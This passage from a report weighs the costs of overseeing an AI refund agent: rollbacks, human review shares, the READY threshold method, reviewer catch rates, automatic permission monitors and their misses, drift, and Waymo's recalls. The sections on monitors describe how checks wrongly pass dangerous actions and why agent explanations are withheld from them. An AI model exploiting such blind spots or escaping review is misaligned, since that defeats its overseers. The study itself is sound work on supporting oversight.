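Returning the agent to shadow mode costs $0.10 per decision and lets the team watch the fault recur and test a correction on new cases. The incumbent has to take back all the work, which is easy if the agent was handling 1% of the volume but may be impossible if it was handling 100%.

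Restricting the system keeps more of its benefit than stopping it entirely. If the errors are confined to claims over $1,000, the retailer can return those 200 requests a day to staff and leave the other 9,800 with the agent. This is safe only if the team has found the cause, because a fault that first shows up in large claims may also affect small ones, where errors are harder to notice.

Any method the retailer uses to back out may fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* tested rollbacks on a simulated robot arm, and only 79.6% of attempts restored a safe, working state. The paper estimates that this would have dropped to 58.3% if the developers had not checked, before activating each new version, that the system could still recover from it. One check was whether the old version would still load.

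### Rollback drills and the cost of keeping a way back

A rollback drill is a rehearsal on a planned date with a known fault. The retailer could put 20 mistaken refunds into a test copy of its payment system and time how long the staff on duty take to notice them, stop the agent, restore the earlier version and recover the money. It could then use those times in the loss formula instead of guesses.

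A drill also tests whether the written procedure works under awkward conditions. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way of undoing a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of software. It worked in ordinary cases, but if the user was partway through combining two versions, it lost the record of that unfinished work. In the drill, the team should therefore stop the agent during a payment as well as when it is idle, and load the old version with the current memory and tools.

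A system can take hours to recover even when it has a good copy to return to. According to paddo, Microsoft's Azure Front Door had both a staged rollout and a known-good snapshot in October 2025, yet an outage lasted eight and a half hours. The fault arose when the service applied customers' settings across two versions of its control system, a combination Microsoft hadn't tested. A rollback also temporarily leaves two versions running together, because some machines return to the old version before others.

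The agent becomes harder to remove the longer it has been deciding requests. During the canary, staff still decide 9,900 requests a day and can easily take back the other 100. If only 20 of the original 100 employees remain a year after full launch, and each can decide 100 requests a day, they can handle only 6,000 of the 30,000 requests that arrive while the agent is offline for three days, leaving 24,000 customers waiting. If the fault can't be fixed, the retailer has to hire and train 80 people.

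The remaining staff may also be slower and less accurate than before. They will have seen few ordinary requests for a year, and the policy and the products will have changed. Reviewing the agent's decisions gives them some practice, but judging a proposed answer is probably easier than reaching one alone.

The retailer can pay to keep that ability. If a staff decision costs $3, the same as a review, leaving a random 5% of requests with people costs $1,500 a day. The agent would handle the same requests for $50, so the difference is about $530,000 a year. This would keep the equivalent of five people in full practice and let the retailer keep comparing their decisions with the agent's. Leaving only the claims over $1,000 with staff costs $600 a day and protects the cases where errors are most expensive, but staff would get no practice on small refunds.

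Keeping an earlier version of the agent as a fallback costs much less than keeping staff. Running it in shadow mode on 1% of requests costs $10 a day and shows whether it still works with the current tools and policy. It can't replace the staff entirely, because the supplier may withdraw the language model it uses, and reverting won't help if the fault comes from a weakness both versions share, such as vulnerability to the same trick.

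## Steady state: monitoring and human review as running costs

Suppose the canary goes well and the retailer promotes the agent until it decides all 10,000 refund requests a day. The retailer still has to pay for monitoring and human review, because its customers, its policy and the agent's software keep changing.

### What the retailer still pays for

Every decision needs a log entry detailed enough to reconstruct it later, including the agent's inputs and actions and the versions of the model, instructions and returns policy it used. Automatic checks scan each decision for obvious faults, such as a refund larger than the order. Staff audit a random sample of finished decisions and decide the cases that the agent or an automatic check passes to them. The team has to retest the agent after every change.

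Human review is by far the largest cost. With computing at $0.10 a decision and review at $3:

daily cost = $1,000 + $30,000 × review share

| Review share | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed at 100 reviews a day each | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | $1,300 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 30 | $10,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 100 | $31,000 |

If staff can decide a request for $3, reviewing every agent decision costs $1,000 a day more than having no agent. The savings therefore depend on how few decisions need human review, and on whether people review the ones that need it.

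### Review before an action and audit after it

A reviewer who checks a refund before it goes out can prevent a mistake, but the customer has to wait. An audit a week later is too late to prevent that mistake, but it shows how often the agent makes mistakes and may reveal a fault before it causes more losses.

Review before payment should concentrate on the requests most likely to go badly wrong, but an audit has to include a random sample of all decisions, even those the agent made with high confidence. If staff saw only the low-confidence cases, they would never learn about the agent's high-confidence mistakes.

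*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software for both monitoring and human review. Before an agent acts, the software checks the proposed action against fixed rules. It denies the action if any rule forbids it, even if another rule allows it. It sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the case. Otherwise, it allows the action.

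The software then records the decision, the reasons, the evidence and the policy version, so an auditor can replay the decision under the rules that applied at the time. Each record includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the previous record, which makes later tampering visible. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rewrite it from the start, so a copy of the latest fingerprint must be stored elsewhere.

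The software reached the correct outcome in 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. In a smaller test of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, the rule-based systems were more cautious than two human annotators and agreed with them less closely than a language model did. This kind of caution adds to running costs, since each extra 1% of requests that the rules send to staff costs the retailer $300 a day.

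### Why a 1% audit is slow to find severe errors

Auditing a random 1% of decisions means checking 100 a day, which costs $300. This works well for ordinary errors. If the agent makes them in 1% of cases, auditors will find about one a day, and a doubling of the rate would usually be noticeable within two weeks.

Severe errors are much harder to find. Suppose the agent makes one severe error in every 10,000 decisions, or about one a day. Each has a 1% chance of being sampled, so auditors would wait 100 days on average to see the first, with a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. By the rule of three, they would have to check about 30,000 decisions, which takes 300 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In those 300 days, the agent would make about 300 severe errors, costing $600,000.

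Auditing 10% of decisions would reach the same 30,000 reviews in 30 days. The reviews would cost $90,000 either way, but severe errors during the audit would cost about $60,000 instead of $600,000. Auditing heavily in the first weeks at full volume and cutting back later therefore makes more sense than spreading the same reviews over a year.

The retailer can also focus its reviews on the claims where severe errors are most likely. If 80% of these errors occur among the 200 daily claims over $1,000, checking all 200 before payment costs $600 a day. The retailer still needs to check a random sample of smaller refunds, because a fraudster who learns that staff check large claims may submit many small ones.

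### How READY chooses a review share

An agent that can identify its doubtful answers needs less human review than one that can't. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, built a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) around this idea. Their paper, *READY or Not*, assesses the agent and its reviewers as one system.

In the version they tested, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The organisation accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold and sends it to a person if it doesn't. The reliability of the whole system is

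reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the accuracy of the answers that come out of human review. The cost per case is

cost = *k* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

where *k* is the cost of computing and *v* is the cost of a review. With *k* at $0.10 and *v* at $3, this gives the retailer's daily cost formula.

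Raising the threshold sends more cases to people, which costs more and usually makes the accepted answers more accurate. READY looks for the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target:

1. The team runs the agent on a set of cases with known answers, and saves each answer and its stated confidence.
2. On half of the cases, it finds the threshold that needs the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least five percentage points above the target.
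3. It freezes the threshold.
4. It applies the threshold to the unused half. The system qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The margin and the unused cases guard against choosing a threshold that looked good only by luck. Across 31 targets and 16 AI systems, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

With 10.9% of cases going to review, the system GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target of 76%. It did not qualify because the lower bound of the estimate was 72.5%, which is below the target.

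### Similar accuracy, different review costs

Chatrath and colleagues tested the 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records. For example, a system might have to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and choose one of four verdicts, two of which meant that the record couldn't settle the question.

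GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help on the 375 cases used to choose thresholds, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the held-out cases to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 50%. The reported reliability figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives

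0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

At the retailer's prices and volume, a difference of 9.6 percentage points in review share would be worth $2,880 a day.

The exact gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 deserves some caution because systems tend to state only a few confidence levels, so the threshold can move only in jumps. Both systems overshot the target, with estimated reliability of 86% and 83%. In a more extreme case, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 shrank to about five points when the researchers also counted serious flaws in how a system reached its verdict as failures.

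### The assumption about reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases the systems sent to people would end with the right answer, but no clinicians reviewed those cases. Under this assumption, no threshold could raise overall reliability above 90%, because the accepted answers were always less than 90% accurate.

If reviewers were 80% accurate instead, Sonnet 5 would need to send 41.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 would need to send 68.8%. Nine of the 16 systems could qualify only by sending every case to a person. The paper also calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen threshold would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

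Reviewers may well do worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, because the agent sends them the cases that are hard for it. Their accuracy also depends on how often they catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of the cases it passes on, and reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they catch 75% of the errors, 90% of the cases end up right. If they catch only 14%, about 66% end up right, which is below even Sonnet 5's threshold.

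Catch rates also determine whether a review is worth paying for. A $3 review of an ordinary refund breaks even when

error rate among reviewed cases × catch rate × $80 = $3

so the error rate multiplied by the catch rate has to exceed 3.75%. Suppose the agent makes 100 ordinary errors a day, and the 1,000 decisions it is least sure about contain 50 of them. Reviewers who catch 80% of those prevent 40 errors, which saves $3,200 for $3,000 of review. Reviewers who catch half save only $2,000. If the retailer chose the 1,000 decisions at random, they would contain about ten errors, and even perfect reviewers would save just $800. Random audits are worth paying for as measurement, but they rarely pay for themselves by preventing ordinary errors.

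READY's basic measure also counts every failure equally, so severe errors still need a separate limit, as in Lonkar's rule. READY allows such a limit but doesn't require it.

### Counting every step

READY counts finished cases, but people can also step in partway through a task. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, calculate oversight costs for each step. Their formula amounts to

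cost per case = *m* × steps + (*p* − *m*) × steps sent to people + *λ* × errors in unreviewed steps

where *m* is the cost of a step by the agent, *p* is the cost of a step by a person, and *λ* is the cost of an error. A person's step replaces the agent's in this formula, whereas in READY the organisation pays for both. The formula also puts a price on errors, so an organisation can weigh them directly against the cost of review. READY sets a reliability target first and then looks for the cheapest way to meet it.

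Pal and Bhattacharya applied their method to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. They trained a simple simulated agent on the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent chose the step that had most often come next in past records, but passed the decision to a person if the situation was rare, involved a lot of money, or had led to many different next steps in the past.

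| Steps sent to people per case | Cases with no wrong step by the agent |
|---|---|
| 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 1.90 | 45.2% |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 0.76 human steps per case, or about $2.20 if a human step costs $3 and an agent step costs $0.10. But six more cases in every 100 fail, so the change saves money only if a failed case costs less than about $37. At the retailer's $80 per error, it would lose money.

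The completion rates are a poor guide to how today's agents would perform. The simulated agent wasn't a language model, and the test counted any step as wrong if it differed from what the company had done. The test also didn't allow for human error.

More generally, the share of steps an agent can take alone can be much higher than the share of cases that need no person. With one setting on the full records, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases needed no person. With a stricter setting, these figures were 53.3% and 7.1%, so a company whose agent handles half of all steps alone may still need someone to look at nearly every case.

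### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

The best recent evidence on reviewers comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic has since replaced many of these requests with an automatic check, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

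The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Another limitation is that Anthropic sells the product that did better. Willison's (2026) blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as the announcement. He accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

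In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Plans arrive less often and give users something to think about. Users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how well they catch errors. Still, it suggests that a refund reviewer would pay more attention to a few summaries of difficult cases than to hundreds of approval requests.

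Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for inspection. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users choose their own settings, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

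A refund reviewer has a different job from a programmer approving commands, so the retailer shouldn't assume a catch rate of either 14% or 90%. It can measure its own rate by adding known mistakes to the review queue. Adding twenty a week would cost $60 a week in review time, and after three months the retailer would know the rate to within about six percentage points. The software must block payment on these cases whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic took the same precaution, so nothing dangerous ran when someone approved its planted command.

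Reviewing 10% of cases takes ten people if each checks 100 a day, but the cases an agent refers for review are likely to take longer than average. If those cases take twice as long, the retailer needs 20 reviewers, and more when demand jumps, or it has to accept quicker checks.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code before the automatic check became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

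Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit this explanation but don't show that experienced users catch more errors. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions and people who give up may also have differed from the start.

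This way of working suits a programmer who watches one agent on a screen. The refund agent makes about 417 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to follow as they happen. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar problem in programming, where reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The retailer would have to build interruptions into the software, for example by having it stop payments if refunds in one product category suddenly triple.

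Some companies may be growing warier of removing people from these decisions, but the evidence is weak. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said the same. The August survey had only 140 respondents, including some whose organisations had no such agents. The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers, and the August group included more people with the final say on buying AI.

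### Monitors that miss faults

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks, but they still miss some kinds of problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier, two-stage version of the check. A quick filter blocked anything that looked suspicious, then a slower and more expensive check reconsidered only what the filter had blocked.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
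|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removed most of the false alarms but also released some actions that the filter had been right to block. If the retailer used a check with these error rates and sent every alarm to staff, the quick filter alone would produce about 850 false alarms a day, costing $2,550. Both stages together would produce about 40, costing $120. The saving is worthwhile only if it exceeds the cost of the extra missed errors.

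The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. A refund check could fail in the same way if it took a customer's angry message as proof that staff had promised her money.

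The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. It also found that adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the check worse at spotting overreach. If the agent's actions keep getting blocked, the system escalates to a person.

Two monitors built on similar language models may share blind spots, so the retailer shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if their errors were independent. Its random audit also needs to include decisions that passed every check, because nothing else will show what the checks miss.

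### Drift and late outcomes

An agent can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when customers start returning different products, a supplier rewrites its delivery records, or fraudsters find a new trick. Engineers call this drift. Hospitals have studied it for longer than most organisations, but there is still little direct evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa et al., 2026) found only 18 studies that met its criteria, and few of those monitored AI in live care.

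Drift may not show up in average performance. According to the review, Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically meaningful changes in the data with no obvious drop in overall performance. In a study by Chi and colleagues (2022), a model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted probabilities had become less accurate.

A system like READY is vulnerable to this second kind of drift because it relies on a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose the retailer's staff review every decision with a stated confidence below 95%, or 10% of all decisions. The agent then becomes slightly overconfident, and its stated confidence rises from 94% to 96% on some decisions. The review share falls to 5%, and the retailer appears to save $1,500 a day, but decisions that staff used to check now go through unreviewed. An unexplained fall in the review share should therefore prompt an audit.

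Monitoring can also make a good system look bad. El Arab and colleagues cite research on models whose warnings lead doctors to act. If a model warns that a patient will get worse and treatment prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records could teach it to stop giving useful warnings. Similarly, if the refund agent blocks a fraudster who then gives up, the retailer has no record of a fraud taking place. The retailer can keep such cases separate and have experts judge them from the evidence available when the agent made its decision.

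Late outcomes were already a problem in the canary, and they cost more at full volume. Payment disputes can take 30 days to surface, and the agent makes 300,000 more decisions in that time. If the rate of ordinary errors doubled from 1% to 2% over those 30 days, the extra 3,000 errors would cost $240,000. Recent weeks will also look better than they are, because many of their disputes haven't arrived yet. The retailer can correct for this by comparing decisions at the same age, for example by the share of each week's refunds in dispute after ten days. For faster warnings, it needs signals that are available immediately, including complaints, repeat requests, the average refund and the share of cases going to staff. None of these measures correctness, but auditors can use a sudden change in any of them to decide where to look.

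### Retesting after changes

Chatrath and colleagues limit each READY result to the agent, tools and kinds of cases in the test, so the retailer has to run the agent again if it changes the model, adds a tool or gets a different mix of customers. If it only sets a new reliability target or pays reviewers more, it can recalculate the threshold from saved runs. If it changes its definition of a correct refund, it can rescore the saved runs, provided they include all the data the new definition requires.

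For changes to policy rules, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of old cases under both versions and listing every case where the outcome differs. The retailer could do something similar with the agent. Rerunning 2,000 old requests costs $200, and if 3% of the decisions change, reviewing those 60 costs $180. Some of those decisions will change only because the agent's answers vary from run to run.

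This comparison finds new mistakes cheaply, but it can't find mistakes that both versions make, and it becomes less useful as the old cases age. A full review of 2,000 fresh decisions costs $6,200, including computing, so the retailer might use the comparison when it edits the agent's instructions and the full review when its supplier replaces the language model.

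## Scale: what changes when volume and scope grow

The agent now decides all 10,000 refund requests a day, and the retailer wants it to do more. Its work can grow in three ways, and how useful the earlier evidence is depends on which.

| Growth | Example | Earlier evidence that still applies | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same decisions | 100,000 refund requests a day | Error rates, if the mix of requests stays the same | Whether reviewers, payment systems and emergency procedures can cope |
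| New kinds of cases or places | Refunds on furniture, or in another country | Some, depending on how much harder the new cases are | Error rates on the new cases |
| Wider permissions or more agents | Closing accounts, or dividing the work among several agents | Little beyond the old task | The new actions, and how actions or agents combine |

### More of the same decisions

Suppose a merger brings the retailer ten times as many requests of the same kind. The shadow run's upper bound of 0.1% on the severe error rate now allows up to 100 severe errors a day instead of ten, at a daily cost of up to $200,000. Each customer runs the same risk as before, but if the retailer can afford only ten severe errors a day, it now needs a bound of 0.01%, which takes 30,000 decisions without a severe error.

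Those decisions now arrive in about seven hours, but checking them hasn't become any faster. Ten reviewers would need 30 working days.

Rare faults also appear more often as volume grows. A fault that affects one request in a million would appear about every 100 days at the old volume and every ten days at the new one.

### Costs that stay fixed, grow or jump

Some costs are fixed. Monitoring software that costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain costs about $550 a day at any volume. A random audit is also a fixed cost if the retailer only wants to estimate the error rate, since a larger volume doesn't require a larger sample.

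Other costs grow in proportion to volume. Computing costs rise from $1,000 to $10,000 a day, and review costs rise from $3,000 to $30,000 if people still review 10% of decisions. Including monitoring software, the cost per decision falls only from about 45 cents to 41 cents, so the retailer saves little from scale unless it can safely review a smaller share of decisions.

The third kind of cost rises in steps. A team of 100 people can review 10,000 decisions a day, and the next 1,000 require ten more trained people. Hiring takes weeks, but demand can jump overnight. Suppose the agent sends low-confidence requests to reviewers, and a courier strike raises their share from 10% to 30% of all requests. Reviewers then receive 30,000 cases a day and finish 10,000, so after three days 60,000 customers are waiting. When the strike ends, ordinary cases again take up all of the team's time, so the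 backlog never shrinks.

Twenty extra reviewers would cost $6,000 a day. The backlog would still reach 54,000 cases, but the extra reviewers could clear it in 27 days. A cheaper precaution is to decide beforehand which cases can wait and when to stop accepting new ones.

### Why copies of one model fail together

If the agent misreads a new returns policy, every copy makes the same mistake on every request the policy covers. A hundred employees who misread the policy will probably misread it in different ways, and some will ask a colleague.

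Suppose the agent makes an average of ten severe errors a day at the new volume. If the errors are independent, the daily number will usually be between 4 and 16, and a day with more than 25 would happen about once in 150 years. But the same average could come from 99 days without a severe error and one day with 1,000, costing $2 million. Such a day could happen when a new trick spreads or a supplier sends bad data.

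A 14-day canary has an 87% chance of missing a kind of day that occurs once in 100 days. If bad days occur at random, 14 clean days are still consistent with 19% of days being bad, however many refunds the agent decided. Running the canary for longer would help more than giving it more customers, because the retailer needs to see more kinds of days.

Copying also has an advantage, since developers can correct a mistake in every copy at once, which is much harder to do with 100 employees.

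### Reusing evidence in a new setting

Nubank used one development method for five customer-support agents, but built separate tools and tests for each task. Gupta and colleagues report that customer satisfaction with the card-management agent came within 1.1 points of the score for expert staff. The debt-management agent fell 23.6 points short, even though its score had risen by 40 points. Nubank could reuse the method for new tasks, but a good result on one task was a poor predictor of the result on another.

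Old evidence may still be worth something. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that organisations often either count all of it or discard it. They propose a way to count part of it. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through the winter without a failure and now faces the summer. Let *X*ₐ be its chance of failing in a random winter scenario, and *X*ᵦ its chance in a random summer one. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

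- There is an 80% chance that *X*ₐ is at most 0.01%.
- There is an 80% chance that *X*ᵦ is at most 0.01%.
- There is a 90% chance that *X*ᵦ is no higher than *X*ₐ.

The third belief is the assumption about relative difficulty. Data about the two seasons support it. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are hazardous, compared with 9% of summer ones.

Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would pick one as its starting point, or prior. This method considers them all and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. After *n*ₐ winter scenarios and *n*ᵦ summer scenarios without a failure, each possible pair of failure rates gets its starting probability multiplied by the chance that it would produce such a clean record:

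(1 − *X*ₐ)^*n*ₐ × (1 − *X*ᵦ)^*n*ᵦ

The confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 0.1% is the share of the total weight on pairs whose summer rate is within that limit.

The paper reports a confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios and none from winter. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and the paper estimates that they can replace about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because the assessor still allows a 10% chance that summer is worse, in which case clean winter results are weak evidence about summer.

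The reported percentages may be too high. The paper omits its proof, and a prior can fit all three beliefs yet give a lower figure. One such prior puts 70% probability on both failure rates being 0.01% and 10% on each of three other cases: a winter rate of zero with a summer rate just above 0.1%, both rates just above 0.1%, and a winter rate of 100% with a summer rate of 0.01%. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of about 85%.

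The retailer could use the method if it moved the agent from disputed claims to simple ones. But large refunds attract more fraud than small ones, so the retailer has no grounds for the third belief when it moves the agent from small refunds to large ones. The method also requires that the agent hasn't changed, so a new version would need a different argument.

Salako and Muhammad found that error records that don't identify the type of error can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. If the retailer's log counts errors without separating wrong payments from wrong refusals, it's a poor basis for predicting losses on large claims, where a wrong payment costs far more.

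### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis now drive more miles in more places. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. In a March update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo had reported reductions of 82% and 92%, so the safety record held while total mileage grew by 60%.

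The number of crashes still rose with the mileage. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the cars would have about 180 crashes over 271 million miles, while human drivers would have roughly 1,020 over the same distance. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week will have two or three injury crashes a week. News reports of crashes can therefore increase even if the car is as safe as before.

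Researchers outside the company reached a similar overall conclusion with less data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the 4% may have been chance. The differences between cities are still a reason to report each one separately. IIHS also warns that the national reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, partly because companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

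Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its current cities get little or no snow. Two later recalls involved roads unlike city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Millions of miles on city streets would have provided little evidence about the construction-zone fault.

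### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus started moving again too early. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of a software update.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected software from the August 20 release to the November 5 release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the miles the fleet drove before August were not evidence that the updated software was free of it.

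The update didn't end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about software updates. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a car in Austin prompted a remote worker on January 12, 2026, to check whether a bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports another case on March 25.

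A simulated test could have revealed the original fault if the simulated bus had kept its lights flashing after the car stopped. A short canary release might easily have missed it, especially during school holidays. The crash record could not have revealed it, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Similarly, if the retailer tracks only refunds that lose money, it could miss an agent that exposes a customer's address, because the exposure may cost the retailer nothing that day.

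### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later.

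The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. Ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of them, and in more than 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Each car could usually handle a dark traffic signal, and Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The problem arose from combining many cautious cars with a limited number of people. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

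In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request takes a minute to answer and all 70 workers are free, seven cars asking at once all get an answer within a minute, but if 829 ask at once, the last one waits about 12 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how close such teams usually are to their limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven self-driving companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene.

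Waiting cars can also make the problem worse by blocking one another. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis did this, so workers might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He also suspects that the industry lacks good systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, though he presents this as speculation about Waymo's case.

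Part of the burden fell on people outside Waymo. City officials told a hearing that they had called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and had been kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The head of the city's emergency department said that responders had to move many stalled cars. Waymo said in its January filing that it knew of two such cases.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. A canary with 20 cars would have seemed to confirm this, because 20 cars can't overwhelm 70 workers. Keeping the fleet small made the early stages safe, but it also made the staff shortage hard to see. Developers could have found the shortage without a power cut by sending the remote team several hundred simulated requests at once. They could also have tested what the cars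 would do if no answer came.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars need to send fewer of them. The retailer could similarly tell the agent about a courier strike once, instead of letting it refer each late parcel to a reviewer.

### Wider permissions

An agent's good record on refunds is no evidence that it will handle account closures well, because it has never closed an account. New permissions can also create risks when combined with old ones. An agent that can change a delivery address and order a replacement might be tricked into sending the replacement to a thief, even if it handles each action well separately. Five permissions form 10 pairs and ten permissions form 45, not counting longer sequences.

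The retailer should therefore add one permission at a time and start each with previews. It can also widen the range of tasks without giving the agent final authority. Nubank's agents discuss debt and credit limits but, according to Gupta and colleagues, make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about either.

### Teams of agents

The retailer might also have several agents handle each refund, with one reading the customer's message, another checking the order, and a third making the payment. Even if all three run on a model that did well alone, they may behave differently as a team.

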